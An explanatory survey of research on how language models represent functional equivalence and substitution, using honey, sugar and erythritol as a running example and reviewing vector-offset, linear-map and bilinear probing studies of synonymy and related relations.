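# How language models represent functional equivalence, and where those analogies break

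## What functional equivalence means and how it is looked for inside a model

Two things are functionally equivalent when one can do the other's job for a stated purpose in a stated context. Honey can replace sugar for feeding yeast, but not for making a low-carbohydrate dessert. Language models learn to predict text from very large collections of it, which contain many claims that one ingredient, machine part or programming command can replace another. A model that answers questions about replacements correctly must hold some information about them in the numbers it computes. Researchers want to know what form that information takes, and whether it includes the conditions under which a replacement works.

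Functional equivalence is defined relative to a purpose and a context, and changing either can change the answer. "Can honey replace sugar?" can't be answered without them, because sugar sweetens, feeds yeast and browns a crust. The purpose specifies which of these functions matters, and the context adds any other requirements the result must meet, such as a limit on carbohydrate. Substitution means using one thing in place of another, and context-specific validity means that a given substitution works in this context, whether or not it works in others.

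### Sugar, honey and erythritol

*Sugar Levels Determine Fermentation Dynamics during Yeast Pastry Making* (2022) explains that baker's yeast prefers glucose and turns sugars into carbon dioxide and ethanol. The carbon dioxide makes dough rise. Table sugar is sucrose, a molecule of glucose joined to one of fructose, and honey contains the same two sugars in free form. *Kombucha Fermentation of Olympus Mountain Tea (Sideritis scardica) Sweetened with Thyme Honey* (2023) reports that honey is about 83% sugars, with fructose at 32–44% and glucose at 23–38%. Honey can also replace sucrose in bread in practice. *Honey as a Sugar Substitute in Gluten-Free Bread Production* (2024) found that some doughs made with honey instead of sucrose rose more slowly, but their height did not differ significantly from that of the sucrose dough.

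Erythritol is a sugar alcohol that occurs in small amounts in grapes and melons. *Potential Effects of Low-Calorie Sweeteners on Human Health* (2025) reports that it is 60% to 80% as sweet as sucrose and that the body excretes about 90% of it unchanged. It therefore provides about 0.2 calories per gram, compared with 4 for sucrose. *Nonnutritive, Low Caloric Substitutes for Food Sugars* (2012) says that erythritol withstands heat and suits both baking and low-carbohydrate diets. Baker's yeast cannot use erythritol as food. The University of Adelaide's reference page on the yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, lists positive test results for glucose and sucrose and a negative one for erythritol.

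| | Feeds yeast in a dough | Sweetens a low-carbohydrate dessert |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | yes | no |
| Honey | yes | no |
| Erythritol | no | yes |

In mathematics, an equivalence relation is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if x is related to y, then y is related to x) and transitive (if x is related to y and y to z, then x is related to z). Functional equivalence has all three properties as long as the purpose and context stay fixed, because two things are then equivalent when both do the job, and either can replace the other. For feeding yeast, sugar and honey are equivalent, but erythritol is not equivalent to them because it doesn't do the job.

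A list of sugar substitutes that left out their uses would include both honey and erythritol, and anyone who treated the list as an equivalence relation would infer that each can replace the other. But yeast can't feed on erythritol, so it can't replace honey where the yeast needs food, and replacing erythritol with honey would put the carbohydrate back into the dessert.

But sugar itself breaks the carbohydrate limit, so erythritol can replace sugar in the dessert while sugar cannot replace erythritol. People often look for a substitute because the original fails some requirement, so in everyday substitution symmetry can fail as well as transitivity. Synonyms give a clearer example of transitivity failing. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and it puts "board" in one set with "plank" and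 in another with "committee". "Plank" can replace "board" in talk about carpentry and "committee" can replace it in talk about a company, but nobody would use "plank" for "committee".

*Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (Hauer and Kondrak, 2020) distinguishes absolute synonyms, which can replace each other in every context, from near-synonyms, which can do so only in some. Both relations are symmetric, but only absolute synonymy is transitive. Hauer and Kondrak recover transitivity for near-synonyms by comparing senses instead of words. Each sense of a word belongs to exactly one synonym set, so "board" in the sense of lumber is equivalent to "plank", but this doesn't make "plank" equivalent to synonyms of the other sense of "board". Fixing the sense of a word plays the same role as fixing the purpose and context for an ingredient.

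The same logic applies to things. "Equivalent in this context" and "equivalent in every context" are equivalence relations, but "equivalent in some context" is not, because the context that links x to y may differ from the one that links y to z. Some words are equivalent in every context. Hauer and Kondrak count 69,775 words in WordNet with at least one absolute synonym, including spelling variants such as "liter" and "litre". Such equivalence is harder to find among ingredients and tools, which have many properties and uses.

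### Relations that are easy to confuse with it

Synonymy is a relation between words. Miller and colleagues call two expressions synonymous in a context if substituting one for the other does not change the truth of the sentence. "Honey" and "sugar" are not synonymous even in a bakery. If the baker used honey, "the baker added sugar" is false, even if the dough still rises. This matters in experiments because a model receives only words. Swapping "honey" for "sugar" in a prompt changes what the sentence reports, so a change in the model's internal numbers may reflect that difference rather than whether the recipe still works.

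Similarity comes in degrees and can be judged without specifying a purpose. Miller and colleagues treat synonymy as one end of a scale of similarity, and think similar words can likely replace each other in more contexts than dissimilar ones. Similarity is therefore evidence of functional equivalence, but it can mislead. For example, salt looks more like sugar than honey does, but honey can replace sugar to sweeten a cake or feed yeast, and salt can't.

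Two things share a category when both are kinds of the same thing, as maples and oaks are kinds of tree. Linguists call the relation between a kind and its broader category hyponymy, so "maple" is a hyponym of "tree", and "tree" is a hyponym of "plant". Honey and erythritol are both sweeteners, but the table above shows that a shared category doesn't guarantee that one can replace the other. Things can also substitute for each other without sharing a category, as when someone uses a coin instead of a screwdriver to turn a slotted screw.

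Two things have role correspondence when they occupy matching positions in two structures. The standard example compares the solar system with an early picture of the atom. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) explain in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that the planet plays the same role in one as the electron does in the other, since each orbits a centre. But an electron is not a functional substitute for a planet, because a substitute has to enter the original structure and keep it working. The phrase "plays the same role as" can describe both relations, so a test question that uses it can measure either.

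### Shared surroundings and shared structure

The main theory of how a machine could learn such relations from text alone goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, who in 1954 defined a word's distribution as the units that occur around it, in their positions. The distributional hypothesis is that differences in meaning correspond roughly to differences in these surroundings. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) quotes Harris's example of "oculist" and "lawyer", which share some surroundings but not others. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) illustrates the hypothesis with a small table of word counts. "Apricot" and "pineapple" occur near "boil", "large", "sugar" and "water", whereas "digital" and "information" occur near "arts", "data", "function" and "summarized". Each row of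 counts is a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space. The points for the two fruits are close together and far from those for the other two words. Textbooks usually credit the idea to Harris and the British linguist J. R. Firth, though *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) finds that their theories of meaning differed in many ways.

Words for things that do the same job tend to appear in the same sentences, so "honey" and "sugar" should have similar rows of counts. But a word's row combines counts from every sentence in which it occurs, including both bread recipes and low-carbohydrate recipes, so each pair of words gets only one similarity score. Harris also allowed for relations other than similarity, which a linguist can state when the surroundings of two words differ regularly. Cao and colleagues point out that he did not systematically work out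 which regular differences correspond to which relations of meaning.

A second theory, from Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), describes analogy as the transfer of a system of relations from a familiar domain, the base, to another domain, the target. Each object in the base gets a counterpart in the target. Relations between objects, such as "revolves around", carry over, but attributes of single objects, such as the yellowness of the sun, do not. Relations that form a connected system take priority, a rule Gentner calls systematicity. "More massive than" carries over from sun and planet to nucleus and electron because it helps to explain the orbit. "Hotter than" does not carry over, because it plays no part in that explanation. Similarity between the objects themselves matters little. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

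A good alignment can still suggest something false. Gentner's later survey, *Analogy* (2025), lists what a reasoner has to check afterwards: the inferences must be structurally consistent, must not contradict what is already known about the target, and should bear on the goal if there is one. The psychologist Keith Holyoak gave the goal a role earlier in the process. He defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal", and in the version that Petersen and colleagues summarise, purpose guides the matching itself, together with a preference for one-to-one correspondence and some weight for similarity of meaning. A language model could work either way. The context could change the representations before they are compared, or a separate check could follow the comparison.

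### How researchers look inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with the key vector of every token it can draw on. The weights are softmax(Kq/√d), where K is the table of keys, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The head then collects information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. As a result, "honey" has one hidden state in a bread recipe and another in advice for diabetics, a distinction that a table of word counts cannot make.

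Many models, including those behind most chatbots, process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "Honey can replace sugar in a low-carbohydrate dessert", the hidden state for "honey" cannot reflect the low-carbohydrate restriction, because the restriction comes later in the sentence. Researchers studying the effect of context therefore have to put the context first or measure the hidden state at a token that follows it.

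Probes are the commonest tool. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states, for example whether the second of two words can replace the first. If it succeeds on new words, the hidden states carry that information in a form the classifier can use. Whether the model itself uses the information is a separate matter. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reasons, and the design that Cao and colleagues use for relations such as synonymy shows the usual precautions. Their probe gives each relation r a score for a pair of words w and v:

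score = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

Here e_w and e_v are the vectors for the two words, and W_r is a table of weights that the probe learns for the relation. Cao and colleagues train and test the probe on different words, so it cannot succeed by memorising them. They also train a second probe on random vectors and subtract its score, which removes whatever score the probe could get just by learning which answers are common. A probe of this form has no separate input for the context, so it can detect that honey works in bread and fails in the dessert only if the context has already altered the two vectors.

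Activation patching tests whether a model uses information in its internal state to produce its answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves part of its internal state, and inserts that part while the model processes a different prompt. Suppose a model accepts honey for feeding yeast but rejects it for the dessert. If inserting a hidden state from the yeast prompt into the dessert prompt makes the model accept honey, then something in that hidden state affects the answer. Patching can show where in the network this influence lies. It is less informative about what the influence is, because one hidden state contains many kinds of information. The state from the yeast prompt might carry over the judgment that honey works here, or only the information that the topic is bread.

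Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the different things a hidden state represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few components, called features, drawn from a long list. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is active and label it, for example "sweeteners" or "dietary restrictions". This method can find candidate features that nobody thought to probe for. Each label is a guess until someone switches the feature on or off and sees the model's output change accordingly.

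Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between a model's vectors with the distances a theory predicts. The researcher measures the distance between the vectors for every pair in a set of items, then calculates the correlation between the measured and predicted distances. With a few dozen ingredients in a yeast context, RSA could show whether the vectors for ingredients that feed yeast are closer to one another than to the vectors for those that do not. Like a probe, RSA describes how the representations are arranged but does not show whether the model's answers depend on that arrangement.

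### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis, fixed similarity, is that a model gives a pair of things the same similarity score in every context. Honey would then be as close to sugar in a low-carbohydrate dessert as in a bread recipe, and so would erythritol. A model that relied on this score would accept a familiar substitute in any context. Adding a score for the context could make the model stricter in some contexts than in others, but it still couldn't favour honey for the bread and erythritol for the dessert, because the added score would be the same for both substitutes.

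Under context-shifted similarity, the context moves the representations of valid substitutes closer together, and nothing separately marks them as valid. Honey should be closer to sugar than erythritol is when the prompt is about yeast, and erythritol should be closer when the prompt is about the dessert. The model would only need to pick the candidate nearest to sugar.

The third hypothesis is that the model has a validity signal, an internal variable that tracks whether a substitution works in a given context, separately from how similar the two things are. The representations of honey and sugar could then be as close in the dessert as in the dough, while the variable had a different value in each. A general signal should also work outside cooking, for instance for a coin that can replace a screwdriver on a slotted screw but not on a hexagonal bolt.

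| Hypothesis | Honey and sugar | Erythritol and sugar | Separate variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed similarity | equally close in both uses | equally close in both uses | none |
| Context-shifted similarity | closer for yeast | closer for the dessert | none |
| Validity signal | distance need not change | distance need not change | "holds" for honey with yeast and erythritol in the dessert, "fails" for the other two |

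Correct answers alone cannot show which of the second and third hypotheses is right, because a model of either kind could get all four cases right. A model with no general method could also get them right if its training text often mentioned honey with bread and erythritol with low-carbohydrate baking. Testing with rare or invented substitutes reduces that risk.

Distance measurements can mislead. A prompt about carbohydrates may bring out the property that honey and sugar share, moving their representations closer together in a context where honey is the wrong choice. This shift would be the opposite of what context-shifted similarity predicts, and a model that picked the nearest candidate would choose honey. Interventions give a sharper test. If a validity signal exists, a researcher should be able to make the model reject honey for the yeast by changing only that signal, while the representations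 of honey and sugar stay as close as before.

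## Relations as vector offsets and linear maps

A model that represents words as points could represent a relation as a vector offset, a fixed step from one point to another. The step from "France" to "Paris" would then also lead from "Spain" to "Madrid". A linear map is more flexible because it can stretch, rotate and reflect the space. If "can replace" took either form, a researcher could estimate it from a few pairs of substitutes and apply it to new words.

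### Analogies by addition and subtraction

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors could complete analogies. For "a is to b as c is to d", they computed b − a + c and chose the word with the nearest vector. An invented example with two coordinates shows the method:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) |
| woman | (1, 3) |
| king | (5, 2) |
| queen | (5.2, 3.9) |

The offset from "man" to "woman" is (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). Adding it to "king" gives (5, 4), and the nearest word is "queen". The four words lie close to the corners of a parallelogram.

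Those vectors came from models that gave each word a single vector, regardless of context. The arithmetic worked for some relations but not others, which led to debate, and later work linked its success to how often the words occurred in the training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the debate.

The arithmetic works less well on the hidden states of a modern language model, which also carry a word's spelling and grammar. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried to filter out this information in Llama-2-7B. They used "concept induction heads", which are attention heads that copy the meaning of an earlier word. Each head has weights that determine what it extracts from a hidden state. They added up these weights for 80 such heads and applied the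 result to every hidden state before doing the arithmetic. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, accuracy rose from 47% to 80%, about the same as when they gave the model five examples and asked it for the answer. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

The test was easier than open-ended prediction because the nearest word was chosen only from that task's list. Even so, accuracy was low on some simple grammatical tasks, and the wrong answer was often one of the words already in the vector sum.

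### Why an offset cannot pair mutual substitutes

Some relations cannot be offsets in any space. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof for antonyms. Suppose that adding v to the vector for "big", w, gives the vector for "small", w'. "Big" is also the antonym of "small", so adding v again must lead back:

w + v = w'

w' + v = w

Putting the first equation into the second gives w + 2v = w, so v = 0 and the two words have the same vector. The same proof applies to any relation that returns to its starting point when repeated. Twelve equal steps from January lead back to January, so "the next month" can't be an offset either.

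The proof requires only that the relation hold in both directions, so it applies to mutual substitutes as well as opposites. For example, sugar and honey can each replace the other as food for yeast. If the same offset led from "sugar" to "honey" and from "honey" back to "sugar", it would have to be zero.

Allowing the offset to miss slightly doesn't help much. If the errors are e₁ and e₂, so that w + v = w' + e₁ and w' + v = w + e₂, then subtracting one equation from the other gives w − w' = (e₁ − e₂)/2, so the words can be no farther apart than the larger error. The offset is therefore accurate only for words already close together. With a zero offset, the method finds the nearest other word, which is the fixed-similarity hypothesis again.

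The proof doesn't apply to one-way substitution, such as erythritol for sugar in a low-carbohydrate dessert, because the same offset doesn't have to lead back from erythritol to sugar. A single offset from ordinary ingredients to their low-carbohydrate replacements is therefore possible. Todd and colleagues also found vectors that make a model produce antonyms. The proof doesn't rule these out, because they work by triggering further computation inside the model.

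### One linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible form. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it holds a hidden state s for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer. By the last layer it has computed another hidden state, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation in between is not linear, but a linear relational embedding approximates it as

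o ≈ βWs + b

Here W is a matrix, b is a constant vector, and β is a number that corrects the scale. If W leaves s unchanged and β is 1, the formula simply adds the offset b to s.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model itself. Call the computation from s to o F. Its Jacobian is a table of slopes, which lists how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Near an example subject s₀,

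F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

where W is the Jacobian at s₀. This has the form Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀. They averaged W and b over eight examples of the relation. The averaged slopes proved too shallow, so they multiplied W by β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They measured each map's faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. Causality measures whether running the map backwards gives a change to a subject's hidden state that makes the model predict a chosen answer. For example, an edit to the hidden state for "Miles Davis" that is meant to produce "guitar" succeeds if the model then predicts "guitar".

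Hernandez and colleagues used a dataset of 47 relations and tested only facts that the model already got right. For 48% of the relations, the map's output matched the model's output on most subjects. The ranges below cover different wordings of the prompt.

| Relation in GPT-J | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Adjective to its superlative | 0.92–0.93 |
| Country to its capital | 0.84–0.87 |
| Athlete to their sport | 0.78–0.81 |
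| Person to their occupation | 0.41–0.46 |
| Company to its chief executive | 0.06 at most |

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, so the last row reflects a failure of the linear approximation. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that one linear step cannot separate so many possible names. The map also fitted badly for the relation between a tool and its task, which is the relation in their dataset closest to functional equivalence. GPT-J answered about 31 of those 52 examples correctly, apparently through a non-linear computation. An offset alone did worse than the full map in every category of relation.

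Faithfulness depends only on the top answer. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, which requires a linear probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for all the allowed answers. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For questions about whether a sentence was in the past, present or future tense, the mismatch was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. Rewording a question sometimes changed the fit, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had found that rewording had little effect. A good fit also doesn't mean that the model's answer is correct, since Llama often failed to recognise subjective statements and the probe could approximately recover these wrong answers from the middle layers.

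### Swaps and multiple substitutes

A linear map can do what an offset cannot and swap two things. In this invented example, the first coordinate identifies the pair and the second identifies the member:

| Thing | Vector | Its substitute | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| sugar | (2, 1) | honey | (2, −1) |
| butter | (5, 1) | margarine | (5, −1) |

Let W keep the first coordinate and reverse the sign of the second. It swaps "sugar" with "honey" and "butter" with "margarine". Applying it twice returns every point to where it started. The offset from "sugar" to "honey" is (0, −2), and adding it to "honey" gives (2, −3), where there is no ingredient.

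Models may contain something of this kind for synonyms. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, gave six models, with 6 to 32 billion parameters, prompts containing five example pairs. They then looked at the 30 directions in which the hidden states varied most. Along each direction they tried to predict the coordinate of the answer word, a, from those of the query word, q, and the separator between them, s:

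a = αq + βs + γ

If α is −1 and the rest is constant, this equation swaps two values. Lee and Vijayan scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The average of the three best scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 for synonyms and from 0.86 to 0.97 for antonyms. This average fell almost to zero when they shuffled the answers.

These scores come from the best few directions and layers, so they don't show that the equation recovers the whole answer. Words in the same example also share a position in the prompt, so a direction that tracked position could score highly without representing synonymy. When Lee and Vijayan disturbed the best directions, three of four models changed their answers at least 96% of the time, but they tested only capitals, sports and products, and counted any change of answer.

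Substitution is harder to represent with a linear map when a thing has many substitutes, because the map returns only one point for each input. If a researcher fits the map by least squares to "sugar" paired with "honey" at (2, −1) and with "maple syrup" at (4, −1), the best output for "sugar" is the midpoint, (3, −1), and a different word might be nearest to that point. The problem is less severe in a language model, which uses the output vector to score every word in its vocabulary. One vector can therefore give high scores to both "honey" and "maple syrup", although their order is still fixed for each input.

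The probe of Cao and colleagues described earlier scores pairs instead of returning a single point, so it can give any number of substitutes a high score. Its scoring formula, e_wᵀ W_r e_v, is bilinear. Transposing W_r gives the score for the reverse relation, so a mutual relation needs a symmetric W_r.

*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compares bilinear, linear and offset probes on eight relations, including "husband", "wife" and "mother". The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to infer "B is A". In a model without this failure, the bilinear probe scored above 95%, while the linear and offset probes stayed near or below the baseline, except that offsets worked for husband and wife. This exception doesn't contradict the proof, because "husband of" and "wife of" are two relations and can have opposite offsets.

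Older models often failed to follow relations in both directions. *The Queen of England is not England's Queen* (Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) tested this by asking models, for example, for a country's capital and then which country had that capital. The best version of BERT or T5 returned to the starting point 17% of the time, and GPT-2 did so 2% of the time. Most models did well on one-to-one relations and much worse on symmetric ones. A model can therefore fail to learn a symmetric relation that its space could represent.

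### What the maps extract

A map that works for one relation may capture something broader than that relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Their main results are for GPT-J, and they found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

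Many maps were interchangeable. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects. Maps for adjective antonyms and noun antonyms also worked on each other's subjects. The map from a word to its first letter could often produce superlatives, probably because "biggest" starts like "big". Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract coarse properties, such as a country or a gender, and encode little about the specific relation.

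This overlap helps explain why the maps compress so well. Storing 47 of them separately takes about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than a million outperformed maps that the researchers had compressed one at a time. The shared structure could also generate maps for relations outside its training set. It scored 0.96 on new arithmetic relations such as "plus 6", but with other kinds of relations it succeeded only when the training set contained a near-duplicate.

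A map fitted to pairs of sweeteners could have the same weakness. It might extract the property "sweetener" and return a familiar sweetener, without capturing which sweeteners can replace which. Testing this would require pairs that share a category but can't do the same job, such as honey and erythritol in a dough.

### What predicts a good fit

One predictor of a good linear map is how often the two words appear together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues studied 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training text is public. In the OLMo models, average co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. Causality was usually above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It didn't matter how early in training this happened. So sugar and honey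 are more likely to have a good map than sugar and a rarely mentioned replacement.

Another predictor of a linear map's faithfulness needs no information about the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) gave models the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a name in the gap. They used the Jacobian to estimate which words the name made the model ready to produce, then checked how highly these estimates ranked the model's answer to a specific question. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. Maps for capitals agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for people's fathers.

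In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. A simpler reading of the hidden state predicted faithfulness better in three of them, though by a wide margin only in Qwen3 8B. The number of possible answers also matters. A map from names to genders can do well by choosing between two words, even though no name is "known for" its gender. Co-occurrence was a weaker predictor here (0.46) than in the earlier work, but Rohweder and colleagues compared it with faithfulness instead of causality and used a newer model.

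Rohweder and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that a relation is linear when the subject is strongly associated with the answer. If that holds for substitution, common replacements should fit a linear map better than improvised ones, such as using a coin to turn a slotted screw, since coins are mainly associated with money. Their results don't test this because they left out relations whose subjects are tasks or ordinary words.

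### Where the context could enter

A linear map produces an output for every input, even when the relation has no correct answer for that input. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about invented people, companies and places. The correct response was to decline, but a model asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in might say the United States. Across 15 relations, the models made up answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues did not test whether linear structure causes the made-up answers. The same risk would arise when an ingredient has no valid substitute in a given recipe, because the map would still rank one of the candidates first.

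The map βWs + b takes only s as input. If W and b stay fixed and "sugar" has the same hidden state in the dough recipe and the low-carbohydrate dessert recipe, the map returns the same substitute for both, and at least one of those answers will be wrong. Context can still affect the output by changing s, as it would under context-shifted similarity, or by changing the map.

An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues shows how a change to the map could work. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and fitted one map for each relation. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When they kept its constant b but replaced βWs with the same term from the largest-city map, it still gave 12 correct capitals. With b alone, it gave none. The constant seems to specify which relation is being asked about, while the other term supplies information about the country.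 Likewise, a constant for "feeds yeast" could favour honey, and one for "suits a low-carbohydrate dessert" could favour erythritol.

A constant for a context, such as dessert, adds the same amount to a candidate's score whatever the candidate is replacing. If the dessert constant adds more to erythritol's score than to honey's when they are replacing sugar, it adds the same extra amount when they are replacing butter. When the context's effect depends on the ingredient being replaced, the model has to combine context and ingredient in some way other than addition.

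Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a mechanism that could do this. They trained small transformers on random facts and found that each subject's vector was roughly a sum of the vectors for its answers, one for each relation. A small non-linear network then selected the answer for the relation in the question. The same network, with its weights frozen, worked on entirely new facts once the researchers set up suitable subject vectors. If purposes worked like relations, the vector for "sugar" could hold both honey and erythritol, and the purpose would determine which one the network selected. The researchers varied only the relation, so whether models treat purposes this way is an open question.

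## Probes for words that can replace one another

A probe that scores pairs of words can accept several substitutes for the same word, unlike a linear map. No one appears to have published a probe trained directly on "can be used instead of", for ingredients, tools or anything else. The nearest evidence comes from studies that probe for synonymy. They usually cover antonymy too, a useful comparison because opposites occur in many of the same sentences but differ in meaning.

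### Words from separate sentences

Cao and colleagues trained their bilinear probe to sort pairs of nouns into seven classes. Six are relations in WordNet: synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (from a word to a broader one, as "robin" to "bird"), hyponymy (the reverse), and the part–whole relation in each direction. The seventh class contains unrelated pairs. The nouns came from texts where annotators had marked each noun's WordNet sense, so "board" could count as a synonym of "plank" only where it meant a piece of wood.

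Cao and colleagues always drew the two words in a pair from different sentences and took each word's vector from the model's final layer. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, which processes text from left to right, and ModernBERT and LLaDA, which use the text on both sides of a word. For comparison, they included fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

No word appeared in both the training and the test data, even in another form, such as "leg" and "legs". This precaution can greatly change the result. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier test of hypernymy in BERT, in which a probe scored above 90% when one word of each pair had appeared in its training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when neither had.

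F1 measures the probe's success by combining precision (the share of its "synonym" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of synonym pairs it finds). The controlled score is this F1 minus the F1 of the same probe trained on random vectors. For hypernymy in LLaMA, the F1 was 0.49 and the controlled score was 0.25, so the probe trained on random vectors scored about 0.24.

| Controlled score | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA |
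|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The probe was best at recognising unrelated pairs, so the vectors carry more information about whether two words are related than about how they are related. For synonymy, the language models did about as well as fastText, so their sensitivity to context barely helped.

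Synonymy is symmetric, so a probe that detects it should give the same result when the two words swap places. Cao and colleagues measured how often the probe correctly classified a pair as synonyms in both orders. After they subtracted the random probe's result, the scores were −0.02 for ModernBERT, 0.01 for LLaDA and 0.02 for LLaMA. The training data never contained the same pair in both orders, so the probe couldn't learn symmetry from examples. But a pair counts only if the probe also classifies it correctly in the original order, and the probe identified few synonyms in that order. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence that the models represent synonymy as a one-way relation.

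In a further test, the researchers removed either the word or its context. They hid the word by masking it or, in LLaMA, by using the vector of the token before it. They removed the context by making each token attend only to itself, or equally to every token. For synonymy in LLaMA, removing the word lowered the score by 0.07 and removing the context lowered it by 0.03, so the little information about synonymy in LLaMA's vectors comes mainly from the word itself. In the other two models, the context mattered slightly more.

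Cao and colleagues see these results as evidence against the view that a model can learn which words are synonyms from context alone. That conclusion depends on the probe, because synonyms may be arranged in a more complicated way that a bilinear probe can't detect. They recommend trying non-linear probes.

### Both words in one sentence

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put both words into the same sentence and got much higher scores. They collected 1,000 pairs each for synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy, hyponymy and unrelated words, and inserted them into templates such as "The word A relates to B". They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in the sentence, then trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Training and test pairs again shared no words.

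In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Cao and colleagues also used, accuracy at the best layer for each relation was 0.74 for synonymy, 0.75 for hypernymy, 0.84 for hyponymy and 0.98 for antonymy. Synonymy scored lowest, just below hypernymy, but it scored higher than hypernymy when Diera and Scherp averaged over all layers (0.72 against 0.66). In GPT-2, a much smaller model, the best scores were 0.54 for synonymy and 0.73 for antonymy.

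They also measured cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. In Llama's middle layers, pairs of words had almost the same average similarity whether they were synonyms, opposites or unrelated. The comparison isn't exact, because they measured similarity without the template sentences. But the result suggests that overall similarity isn't enough to identify a synonym, let alone a word that can replace another.

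Diera and Scherp then used a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of the hidden state the probe relied on. The autoencoder describes each hidden state with up to 32,768 features, and a linear probe on those features gives relation t the score

score_t = b_t + Σᵢ w_{t,i} fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, w_{t,i} is its weight for the relation, and b_t is a constant. For each relation in Llama, they selected the 256 features with the largest weights, positive or negative. In the ablation test, they set these features to zero in pairs that had the relation. The probe then stopped correctly labeling 24% of synonym pairs and 62% of antonym pairs. In the injection test, they added the features to unrelated pairs, and the share that the probe assigned to the relation rose by 66 percentage points for synonymy and 79 for antonymy. Randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the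 effect.

All these effects are changes in the probe's answer, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's output. Some change was inevitable, because they chose the features for their large weights, and setting a feature to zero removes its term w_{t,i} fᵢ from the score. The ablation does suggest that the antonym label depends on a fairly small group of features, while information about synonymy is more spread out. It is unknown whether Llama itself would start to treat two words as synonyms after the same change.

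### Why the antonym results differ

In both studies synonymy is among the hardest relations to read. Antonymy is the easiest in one and among the hardest in the other, at least for ModernBERT and LLaDA. The designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Cao and colleagues | Diera and Scherp |
|---|---|---|
| Words | nouns | nouns, verbs and adjectives |
| Antonym pairs | 137 | 1,000 |
| Placement | different sentences | same template sentence |
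| Vectors | one per word, final layer | average over the sentence, best layer |
| Score | F1 minus the F1 for random vectors | accuracy |

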